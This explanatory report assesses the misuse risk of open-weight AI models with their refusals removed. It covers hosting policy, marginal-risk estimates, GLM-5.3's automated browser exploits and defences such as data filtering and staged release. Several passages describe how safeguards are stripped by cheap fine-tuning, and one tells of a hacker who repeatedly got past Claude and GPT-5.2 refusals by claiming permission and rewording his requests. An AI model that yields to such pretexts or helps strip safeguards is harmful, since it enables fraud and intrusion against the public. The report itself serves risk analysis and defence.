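Downloads are a rough measure of demand. Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads for the 8,608 repositories, and the 20 most popular accounts supplied nearly 86% of those downloads. One ordinary Qwen model alone had 38.4 million. Download counts don't measure how many people used the models, because one person may download the same model repeatedly and a single download can serve many users.

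### What Hugging Face's policy forbids

Hugging Face's content policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*, prohibits "content designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. These provisions on malicious software include no general rule against removing a model's refusals.

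The first rule depends on what a model is designed for. An uploader can remove a model's refusals so that it will discuss medicine or write violent fiction, and the same change may also cause it to help with hacking. The second rule could cover far more, but it would be hard to apply literally because many unaltered models will write malicious code for a user who gives an innocent explanation.

Another clause is stricter because it applies whatever the uploader's purpose. In *Hugging Face Content Policy*, ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, quotes a duty to "take appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that uploaded content could be used to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Someone who removes all of a text model's refusals would find it hard to argue that they had minimised the risk of terrorist propaganda. But ConductAtlas labels this as a rule for Australian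 users, so it may not bind everyone.

Impersonation is even harder to fit into the policy. *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023), which explained an earlier version of Hugging Face's policy, called consent a core value, including consent to how a person's identity is represented. A text model built to imitate a particular person without permission would clearly conflict with that principle. But a general model stripped of its safeguards doesn't represent anyone until a user asks it to write in someone's name, and by then it may be running on a private computer.

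Hugging Face says it can respond to a problem model by making it less visible, asking the uploader to make it private, restricting who can download it, or disabling access. It can also suspend accounts. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion. This lets other people examine the complaint, but it may discourage a victim of impersonation who doesn't want more attention from reporting.

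### Uneven removals

In early October 2026 Hugging Face removed an altered copy of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still had other altered models on the site in November. One was another version of GLM-5.3, which the uploader said refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it.

A rule about design could explain why Hugging Face removed the first model and kept the second, since only the first was openly promoted as a hacking tool. But it doesn't explain why a different uploader's version of GLM-5.3 also remained. That version was described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its creators claimed to have tested it by producing working malicious software. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left others like it.

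Companies can lawfully hire "offensive" security specialists to attack their systems and find weaknesses, so a moderator can't tell from that word alone whether a model is meant for criminals. A more innocent description isn't reliable either, because an uploader could rename a model without changing its weights.

GitHub has a similar problem with the applications it hosts. Under its *Active malware or exploits* policy, GitHub allows dual-use material for security research and assumes that people post it with good intentions. In *Synthetic media and AI tools*, which covers terrorist propaganda and sexual abuse material among other things, GitHub says it may consider factors such as how a project is configured and marketed. A finished application's configuration can reveal much more about its purpose than a file of model weights can.

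### Whether people should distribute stripped models

Security testers need to write attacks, and a model's refusals sometimes get in their way. Police may use an altered model to simulate a terrorist plot, according to Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a US counterterrorism research consortium who spoke to NPR. Researchers also have to remove models' safeguards to measure the safety gap, and some users are tired of needless refusals.

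Defenders may not all need a model with its safeguards fully removed. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, for example, was enough for Hugging Face to investigate its own break-in. A defender may need only a model that refuses less often in one subject.

The developer of a widely used tool for removing safeguards told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, and that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, existing power structures will become permanent. This argument has some force, because closed developers offer selected organisations access that they deny to the public. He also says that most demand for stripped models comes from legitimate research (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*), but nobody can verify this while people run the models privately.

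Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that models stripped of their safeguards can help defenders look for flaws. But he told Stokel-Walker that they also attract "the bad guys", and that offering them freely to everyone is different from leaving determined criminals to alter models themselves. This difference matters most for large models, which still cost thousands of dollars to alter. Automated tools have already removed much of the work that once deterred casual users from altering small ones.

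Anecdotal evidence suggests that some people with criminal aims want these models. NPR describes a cybercrime forum where someone asked how to get around a model's refusals to make scam calls, and another user recommended a tool for removing them. A member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives for an attack on a building. Neither account establishes that the model gave useful help or that a crime followed.

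Some models with their safeguards removed respond to a plan for a bomb with cheerful praise, which Hunter fears could push an isolated person further towards violence. He worries more about this encouragement than about the information itself. A search engine may return the same facts, but without the praise.

Stokel-Walker reports that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the possible benefits of stripped models don't justify the risk, partly because uploaders lose control of a model once it is public. Andrew Arditi, a researcher who has studied how models refuse requests, told Stokel-Walker that he felt torn. He would like researchers to look for ways to customise models without removing nearly all their restrictions. A hospital could then have a model that answers questions about poisons frankly but still refuses to write a scam. Anyone who downloaded its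 weights could still try to remove the remaining refusals.

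## How much misuse open weights add

Thousands of models stripped of their safeguards are available to download, but that number does not measure how much extra crime they cause. Someone who commits fraud with one might have managed just as well with a closed service, an older model or no AI at all. A release adds only the misuse that would not have happened without it, and nobody can observe that directly.

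### Marginal risk and its baseline

Researchers call the risk added by a release its marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for estimating it, adapted from the way computer security specialists analyse threats. An analyst first describes the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The next two steps are to find out how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models and how well existing defences work against it. The fourth is to estimate what open-weight models add. The fifth is to assess how easily defenders could adapt, and the last is to state the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate.

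The fourth step needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can greatly change the answer. Suppose a region would have 100 impersonation frauds a year without AI, 130 when criminals can use closed models, and 140 after a developer also publishes an open-weight model. The release added 10 frauds a year. Comparing the final figure with a world without AI would give 40, which wrongly attributes to the release 30 frauds that closed models had already made possible.

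Kapoor and colleagues warn analysts who use a closed service as a baseline to check how well its safeguards work before crediting it with preventing misuse. They applied their six steps to seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of the analyses incomplete. Those six studies may still be right about the dangers they describe, but they don't establish on their own that open weights increased those dangers.

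Several of the authors worked for organisations that publish or host open-weight models, including Meta and Hugging Face, but their method can still produce answers those organisations would not like. For example, they concluded that open-weight image models add considerable risk of non-consensual sexual images, because someone can fine-tune a model to depict a particular person and share it with people who have no technical skill.

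### Impersonation fraud

Fraudsters and organised groups wrote in real people's names to obtain money long before language models existed, and skilled humans can still write phishing emails about as well as AI can. Closed models are also part of the existing risk, since workers in Southeast Asian scam operations used ChatGPT every day. Existing defences include email filters, which, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, can catch a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it. Banks also look for suspicious payments, and a careful clerk who gets a payment request in a director's name phones the director to check.

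An open-weight model adds very little misuse risk when the task is a single email. A closed model or an older open-weight model will often write the same message if the user leaves out its purpose.

Open weights may add much more for a group that runs thousands of conversations. On a closed service, the company can detect the pattern of activity and close the group's accounts, which it can't do if the group runs a model on its own equipment. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe, formerly the technical lead for AI security at Meta, lists long investment and romance scams, run with minimal human supervision, among the things fine-tuned open-weight models make possible. But this is a capability rather than a recorded case, and the insiders who have described such operations in most detail named a closed service.

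Defenders can adapt without knowing which model wrote a message. A bank can delay a first payment to a new account, and a company can require a phone call before any urgent transfer. These measures spread slowly because each company has to adopt them and its clerks have to follow them.

The largest uncertainty is what currently limits the number of frauds. If fraudsters lack people to write messages, a model that writes them cheaply and nonstop could increase fraud a great deal, but if they lack bank accounts to receive the money, many more messages might lead to only a few more thefts.

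### Attacks on software

Kapoor and colleagues assessed one software threat themselves, the automated search for security flaws, and judged the marginal risk to be low. Attackers have an advantage because they need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to fix them all. But both sides had used automated search tools for years, and defenders could add language models to theirs. In early 2024 the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open-weight models to find flaws. They also doubted that closed services could reliably tell a criminal's search from a legitimate one.

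They based that judgement on three stated assumptions: defenders would keep better access to the best tools, they would invest in using them, and better models would not upset the balance between attack and defence. Models have since become far more capable, so the assumptions need checking again.

Some of the best evidence comes from *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (2026), by Ament, Edelman and Barry of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They studied the patch gap, the time between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' computers. During that time, anyone who reads the fix can learn about a flaw that most users still have.

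GLM-5.3 built working attacks on all six versions of the Firefox browser released between September 17 and October 26, 2026, using only information that was public when each version came out. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. Similar attempts against Google's Chrome cost about $100,000 in total and failed.

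Before GLM-5.3, exploiting the patch gap took considerable time and expertise, or special access to a leading closed model. Comparing against that baseline gives a reasonable estimate of what GLM-5.3 added, though $1,000 understates the price for a beginner. The team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic test environment. An attacker would also have to get victims to open the malicious page and then use the stolen files.

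The team presented the task as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards interfered. That includes Z.ai's own, even though Z.ai had said that it screened risky requests and monitored the model's work. So for this task, the hosted version offered no visible protection beyond that of a downloaded copy.

A new open-weight model can add more to software attacks than to fraud, mainly because the attacks require more ability. Models that can write a convincing email have been available to download for years, so a better one changes little. Open-weight models that can build a browser attack on their own are much newer, so a single release can add a lot. Mozilla can also repair a browser flaw once and protect everyone who installs the update, whereas no single fix can protect every clerk from fraud. Software attacks are themselves too broad a category for one answer, since Kapoor and colleagues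 treat writing malicious programs as a separate threat that needs its own analysis.

### When similar models already exist

When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it made the marginal-risk argument that even an altered version would add little biological capability beyond that of existing open-weight models. If a new model is no more useful to criminals than the ones they already have, withholding it doesn't protect anyone, because no one can recall the earlier models.

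The argument is sound for one release but less reassuring over many, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. In the invented region, suppose ten more developers each publish a slightly better model, and each model adds two frauds a year. The total rises from 140 to 160. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release added almost nothing, but together they added twice as many frauds as the first open-weight model did.

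Something like this happened with hacking ability in the summer of 2026. The exploit scores that Z.ai published rose by about 8 percentage points from GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3 and by another 22 from Kimi K3 to GLM-5.3, a total of about 30 points between June and August. Moonshot could have described the 8-point increase from its Kimi K3 as modest, but Z.ai could hardly have said the same of the 22-point increase from GLM-5.3.

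This objection shows that a test of added risk cannot serve as a limit by itself, because it permits any total increase as long as each step is small. It doesn't show that any developer's claim is false. It also weakens only half of OpenAI's case, because OpenAI had a fixed reference point in the "High" capability level of its own risk policy, which does not move when a competitor releases a model. A fixed limit would be much harder to set for fraud, because no particular ability marks the point at which a model that writes well becomes dangerous.

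A model can also be easier to misuse than its predecessors when it is about as capable but costs less to run. In AISI's hacking tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, an older closed model. On tasks that both solved every time, Claude cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28. Ease of misuse also depends on a model's size. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year or less. An attacker who insists on running a private copy at home may therefore have to wait longer than one who can rent servers, until someone publishes a small enough model.

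### How many months open-weight models trail

If open-weight models trail closed ones, defenders can use the best closed models first. In July 2026 AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged by 4 to 7 months in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched one released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it used fewer simulations, and a model might stall in them through poor planning as easily as through a lack of hacking skill.

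Several estimates are newer or broader. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index of hacking ability in October. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research, which measured models by how long the hacking tasks they can complete would take a human expert. CAISI's estimate also concerns hacking, and the last three in the table concern general ability.

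| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder, 2026 | Length of hacking tasks | About 5.7 months |
| CAISI, September 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
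| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of general tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |

A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. Lyptus Research found that the length of hacking tasks the best models can handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. It estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by the same 5.7 months, so the best open-weight models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, the gap averaged 8 points, similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

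Past lags may also be a poor guide to the next one. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI cautioned that its July estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

Anthropic used its lead to give selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview. They found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until someone writes a fix and they install it, and the Firefox experiment showed that a published fix can guide attackers to the flaw. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days. Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to distribute them, and shorten the remaining delay.

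The lag between the best closed models and open-weight models is of almost no use against fraud, because criminals already have open-weight models that write well enough for it. Learning what the best closed model can write today therefore gives a bank little warning.

### The dispute over GLM-5.3

On September 29, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased the hacking ability available to malicious actors. They acknowledged that the same ability could help defenders.

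Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, replied in October in *The cyber risk discourse is broken*. He quotes the main passage in a later article, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview "by all measures", and that more than a month after its release there was little public evidence that much had changed. He suggested that if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected that a leak would have led to more security incidents, but as "an acceleration" of existing trouble rather than a sudden leap in risk. He thought people who warned of unprecedented harm had made a prediction that events could prove wrong.

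Lambert and Anthropic were partly answering different questions, since Anthropic described what attackers could now do and Lambert described what they had visibly done. Both could be right if attackers had been slow to start using the model or if other obstacles had held them back.

His comparison with Mythos Preview is also less reliable than he suggests. Anthropic's tests found GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview nearly level, and CAISI's estimate is consistent with that. But Barry's estimate, counted back from August, puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If that is correct, a quiet September is weaker evidence of what would have followed a leak of the stronger model.

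Later in October, a wave of newly disclosed flaws in widely used software became known as "Black October". On October 30, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it, and that he was not a security expert. He conceded that "fine" may have been the wrong word for an expensive and forced change in how the industry handles software. He gave more credit to those who had predicted a period of instability, but still objected to a podcast host calling a leaked Mythos "an actual disaster".

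Black October doesn't settle the argument in Anthropic's favour, because a disclosed flaw is not an attack and many disclosures come from defenders repairing their software. The same wave of disclosures would appear if defenders were using AI to clear a backlog of old flaws, which is roughly what Anthropic's early-access programme was meant to do. Clearing the backlog also creates a risk, since each fix passes through a patch gap.

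By the end of November, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) were calling the moment the biggest change in the history of cybersecurity. Writing in *Cybersecurity Monday*, they compared public indifference to the first weeks of Covid and listed recent trouble, including a $6.34 billion loss at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and breaches at several software companies. They did not identify a model behind any of these events, and one event on the list, a router upgrade that grounded flights, was not an attack.

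Both sides have interests in the outcome. Anthropic competes with open-weight developers, and Lawfare relays a claim, from a single unnamed source quoted by Axios, that every three to five months leading AI companies or their allies lobby Washington to ban open-weight models. Readers can put more weight on the Firefox experiment because it does not depend on either side's motives. It shows that GLM-5.3 can carry out a serious attack cheaply, but Ament and colleagues say they make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall.

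### Why incident counts settle little

Lambert's best evidence was that no attacks were publicly known. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely an attack would be to become public.

Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that criminals had already used GLM-5.3 in a serious attack. Suppose also that if they had, there was a 10% chance of anyone publicly tracing the attack to that model within five weeks. After five weeks without a report, the estimate should fall only slightly:

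(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.47

If the chance of a public report were 80%, the estimate would fall to about 17%. An attack that shut down a power grid would be obvious even if nobody knew which model the attackers had used. The quiet month is therefore fairly good evidence against the most alarming predictions, but poor evidence about ordinary theft and fraud.

An ordinary attack that uses a private copy of an open-weight model is probably hard to trace to that model, because no company has records of its use, and an email or a piece of code rarely identifies the model that wrote it. A company that runs a closed service can search its own records and publish the cases it finds. Counts of known incidents therefore likely understate open-weight models' share of misuse.

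Even the records of closed services miss a lot of misuse. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker with little skill who attacked at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models that he had permission to test the systems. In more than 1,000 sessions, Claude flagged nine violations of its usage policy and GPT-5.2 flagged one, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request. The security firm OALABS reconstructed the attacks from files he had left on a hacked computer, evidence that investigators rarely get.

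The case also shows why a confirmed incident is weak evidence about marginal risk. Uren believes the same hacker could now do as well with an open-weight model on his own machine. If he had used one, the attacks would have been recorded as open-weight misuse, even though he could evidently carry them out with closed models. An investigator would have to know that the offender could not have used anything else before counting an incident as added by open weights.

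The comparison may be different for the newest closed models, because some developers now verify users before giving them the most advanced hacking functions. A criminal who cannot pass those checks gains something from an open-weight model of similar ability. That gain would not appear in incident counts unless someone also identified the model and learned what access the criminal had been refused elsewhere.

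A rising total is also hard to interpret, because it could reflect more attacks, better detection, or more willingness to report attacks. Controlled comparisons of cost and success, such as the Firefox experiment, are more informative about what a model adds, but they cannot show how many people will use it for attacks.

### What defenders gain

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh the added risk of releasing a model against the benefits. For software, some of those benefits are a form of protection.

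Open-weight models can also help defenders. In the Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 relied on a second, unpublished flaw to attack the most recent versions. The researchers reported the flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it on October 27. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to respond to a break-in on its own systems, and The Next Web reports that Cisco has released open-weight models designed to find flaws in code. Defenders can also use a private copy of a model to examine source code, traces of an attack or suspected scams in customers' messages without sending this data to a supplier.

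Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system built to stop one attack can then stop millions more. Defenders also have better access to their own systems than attackers do, and Kapoor and colleagues expected this advantage to grow as machines took over more of the analysis. In *Cyber apocalypse now*, an interview with ChinaTalk, Saxe explains why AI has so far favoured defenders. He does not treat this balance as permanent, because he expects governments to train open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi further and turn them into powerful weapons.

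Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web that Delangue's argument is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. The objection is strong, since the benefits go mainly to organisations with staff who can use them. Mozilla can repair a browser within days, but a small firm may run old software for years and employ nobody who could use a model that finds flaws.

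*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines organisations of this kind. Many have spent little on security because they assumed that attacking them was not worth a criminal's time. Cheaper attacks make that assumption unsafe, and better defensive AI offsets only a limited part of the danger. According to the study, many will probably invest more only after they have suffered substantial damage.

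## Ways to bring safeguards closer to what is promised

A developer can narrow the gap between stated and actual safeguards by building stronger protections into the model's weights, or by describing more accurately how little protection remains once the model is downloaded. Stronger protections in the weights help mainly against misuse that requires specialised knowledge, such as the biology of dangerous pathogens. Impersonation and everyday fraud require only ordinary skills, so accurate documentation and controls at hosting companies probably do more to prevent them.

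### Removing dangerous material before training

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold knowledge it still has. If a developer removes the relevant texts before training, the model lacks that knowledge, so users can't uncover it.

In *Deep Ignorance*, researchers at EleutherAI (a non-profit AI research group), AISI and Oxford tested this idea by filtering dangerous biology material out of a model's training data. A simple program searched each document for a list of dual-use biology terms, and more than 90% of documents passed this check. A small language model then sorted the rest into dangerous material and ordinary science. The strictest version of the filter skipped this second check and removed every document the first had caught. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

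The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. They tested the models with harmless questions on subjects related to biological weapons. In the original set, always choosing the longest of the four answers gave a score of 46%, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer without seeing the question. In the harder of two test formats, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

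The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on specialist text. The filtering held up for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly disabled one of those other safeguards, but not the filtering. A hospital that adapts a filtered model to its own records is therefore unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

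Ten thousand steps is still not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone able to run it could probably run it for longer. The researchers think the real obstacle is finding good specialist text. The collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to produce.

A user can also get around the filter by giving the model the missing information. The filtered models did well when a question came with a passage that contained the answer. One of the safeguards added after training blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage used together. This weakness is less serious because someone who can find the right scientific paper could also read it without a model.

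It is uncertain how well these results apply to leading models, because the test models were small, had no training as chatbots and answered only multiple-choice questions. Casper and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the biology experiments, note that one form of filtering was ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), however, filtering worked better as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, it made training about 7,000 times less efficient at teaching the unwanted subject, but the largest open-weight models have more than a thousand times as many parameters.

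### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot applied a related method to a leading commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that the company removed hacking-related data and practice tasks from the model's development but kept general programming.

Maier (2026) describes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* how Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts. The company had two versions of the model try to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts at each. The version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on the same test, the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 85.7%.

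Without the cuts, the new model would have gained 57.2 percentage points over Kimi K3. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth, so the released model is still far more useful to an attacker than its predecessor.

One likely reason for the small effect is that K3.1 Pro probably kept much of what K3 had learned about security. Moonshot's Kimi announcement describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3. Hacking also depends on programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) uses coding as an example of the conflict between safety and usefulness, because the same skill helps both honest customers and attackers.

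Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that closed models available for at least three months were still ahead. This limit rises whenever closed models improve, so it lets open-weight models become steadily more dangerous as long as they stay behind. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports tests that fit Moonshot's claim but are not very reassuring. On three simulated networks, K3.1 Pro performed about as well as a closed Anthropic model from June 2026, a level no earlier open-weight model had reached.

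Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the model's scores both with and without the safeguard, which few developers do. Outsiders can test the released version but can't repeat the comparison, because Moonshot did not publish the version without the cuts.

### Why filtering cannot remove impersonation

Filtering works for biology because the dangerous knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. The biology researchers contrast this with general tendencies, such as toxic language or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. When two other teams filtered toxic or otherwise harmful text out of training data, some of their models became easier to manipulate. One unconfirmed explanation is that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

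To impersonate a finance director, a model must match the tone, layout and vocabulary of a business email. It learns this from an enormous number of honest emails and letters, and from fiction written in other people's voices. A developer would have to remove most of that text to remove the skill, and the resulting model would be useless for ordinary correspondence.

A narrower filter could remove scam scripts or personal details about private individuals from the training data. Removing scripts would do little, since a model that can write a polite request for payment can write a fraudulent one without having been trained on examples. Removing personal details is worthwhile for privacy, but impersonators can supply the details themselves, as the biology researchers supplied passages containing the answers.

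Other crimes vary in how much specialised knowledge they need. Filtering training data might make a model less able to explain how to make explosives or illegal drugs, though it could also make the model somewhat less useful to chemistry students. It would be much less effective against advice on hiding a plan or moving stolen money, because that advice draws on general knowledge about messaging and banking.

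*Position* (2026) warns that developers could also use filters to censor historical events or political viewpoints, and that filtering a public dataset can affect other developers' models without their knowledge. Few organisations can afford to retrain a large model, which limits who can censor one directly. Developers could partly address the concern about censorship by listing the subjects they removed and how much text they dropped, but Casper and colleagues found that model cards often omit such details.

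### Making safeguards harder to remove

Developers can't filter out skills they want to keep, so some researchers try to protect a model's safeguards instead. Tamper-resistant training aims to make removing a safeguard about as expensive as retraining the model, or to make the model useless if someone tries. In one approach, researchers simulate attacks during training and adjust the weights so that later attacks make less progress.

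Casper and colleagues found that the reported strength of these defences depends heavily on who tests them. Researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other teams attacked such defences, the best withstood only several hundred training steps.

Some of this difference comes from the units. A model usually learns from several examples in each step, so 300 steps at 16 examples each, the number used in the biology experiments, would involve 4,800 examples. A more serious reason is that researchers tend to train a defence against a narrow class of attacks, while a real attacker can choose any method. The TamperBench results also suggest that no current model is very resistant.

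Defences that withstand repeated fine-tuning often damage a model's general knowledge and fluency. Tse and colleagues report that some methods meant to erase dangerous knowledge only hide it, and that attackers have recovered it by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Casper and colleagues report that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A defence that can be undone this easily might deter a curious user but not an organised fraud group.

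Tamper-resistant training could in principle help with impersonation, since it can make refusals on any subject harder to remove. But it can't make a model refuse a request that looks innocent, and it has to stop the most capable attacker willing to share an altered copy, because others can then use that copy without repeating the attack.

Casper and colleagues suggest that these methods might work better during a model's original training. *DETER* (2026) describes one such attempt, which alternates ordinary training with steps that suppress a chosen ability. The method applies to abilities that a model can learn only from texts on a particular subject, so for impersonation it has the same limitation as filtering.

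### Releasing a model in stages

A developer that first offers a model through its own service can see how people use it and correct faults before publishing the weights. Tse and colleagues recommend sorting models into three zones to decide how to release them. In the green zone, the risk is acceptable even if someone alters the model maliciously, so the developer can publish the weights. A yellow-zone model calls for a staged or restricted release, perhaps with access only for vetted researchers. The developer suspends the release of a red-zone model.

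*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) similarly proposes a tiered system in which developers open a model further only when they have credible evidence that they can control the risks. Z.ai's delay before publishing GLM-5.3 is a recent example of a staged release.

Staging could be especially informative about fraud, because real fraudsters try to hide their harmful purpose, while laboratory requests usually reveal it. A few months of monitored service could show how fraudsters word their requests and how many messages they send. The developer could use this information to improve the model's refusals and could share it with hosting companies. The protection would still be limited, because a patient fraudster can wait for the weights and then remove the improved refusals.

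A developer that waits three months to publish a model may find that customers no longer want it, because competitors can overtake it sooner than that. GLM-5.3, for example, passed Kimi K3's score for building exploits within a month of K3's launch. Smaller developers may not be able to afford a hosted service.

Casper and colleagues also discuss keeping part of a model on the developer's servers while users run the rest. The developer would keep some control, but attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small, and communication between the two parts slows every answer. Users would also depend on the developer again, which many of them chose an open-weight model to avoid.

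### Testing altered versions before release

Testing an unmodified model shows only the minimum that a determined user could get from it. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to modify their own models before release and measure the worst result. They also recommend giving outside auditors full access to the weights and repeating the affected tests after any material change to the training data, the model's tools or how it is released.

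Casper and colleagues examined documents for ten widely downloaded families of text models released in 2025 and found only one report of such tests, OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss. Six of the ten documents at least briefly mentioned selecting training data for safety, but none mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release. The developers may have taken these measures without reporting them.

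These tests are most useful for specialised knowledge, where the result could change the decision to release. A developer that fine-tunes its model before release and finds that the model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen can still withhold the weights. The result for impersonation is fairly predictable, since almost any capable model will write a deceptive email once its refusals are gone. Developers are unlikely to withhold a model for that reason, but they could stop implying that its refusals will protect the public after release.

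Cost is a weaker objection here, because removing GLM-5.3's refusals cost Anthropic very little compared with training a leading model. The harder problem is that a developer could make a half-hearted attempt to remove its own model's safeguards and report that they held. Casper and colleagues point out that there is still no standard procedure, and that results vary with the type of attack and its settings. A developer should therefore report how much money and effort it put into the attempt, so readers can judge how hard it tried.

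### A model-card entry for impersonation

Better documentation would show businesses what protection they are getting and what they need to add, though it would not stop a fraudster. A model card could cover impersonation in a single entry with five fields. The figures in this example are invented.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Prohibition | The licence forbids writing as a real person, without that person's consent, in order to deceive others. |
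| Safeguard | Refusal training, plus an output filter on the developer's own service. |
| Does it travel with the weights? | The refusal training does. The filter does not. |
| Test and result | The developer sent 400 requests to the unaltered download without a filter. The model gave usable text for 12% of the 200 requests that stated a deceptive purpose and 91% of the 200 that did not. It refused 6% of 100 legitimate ghostwriting requests. |
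| Result after modification | The developer removed the refusals for about $500 in computing. The model then gave usable text for 97% and 98% of the two sets of harmful requests. |

Each field corrects a different misunderstanding. The prohibition field shows whether users have agreed to any limits on use, which readers can't assume because many models use standard software licences. The third field prevents a developer from describing its hosted service in a way that seems to cover the downloadable model. The last field shows how much protection remains against someone willing to alter the model.

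The test needs both kinds of request, because a developer that reported only the 12% figure would give a misleading impression of safety. The 91% figure isn't necessarily a fault, since many honest users make the same requests, but a company that sees it would know it must check who is using the model and whose name they are writing in. The ghostwriting result would discourage developers from improving their scores by making a model refuse everything.

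A developer could publish all this without revealing how it removed the refusals. If it described its requests and scoring in enough detail, outsiders with suitable hardware could repeat the test on the unaltered download. The developer could keep some requests private so that nobody could train a model to pass the test, and let an independent group check the private ones.

A few hundred requests would add little to a major developer's testing costs, but makers of small derivatives may find them harder to afford. These makers could copy the original entry and add that they had not repeated the test, which would be more honest than copying a policy that implies nothing has changed. The entry would also need a date and model version, because a developer may change its filters or publish new weights.

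### What repositories and hosting companies could do

A repository can inspect the altered models that people upload, although it can't see how anyone uses them. Casper and colleagues describe methods for working out from the weights alone which model descends from which. A repository that had removed a model could use these methods to find copies uploaded under other names. Comparing two models takes little computation, but mapping all the relationships on Hugging Face would require millions of comparisons. Checking new uploads only against removed models should require far fewer. Models made by merging several others would still be hard to trace.

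These methods identify a model's ancestry but not its purpose, so a person would still have to decide which models to remove.

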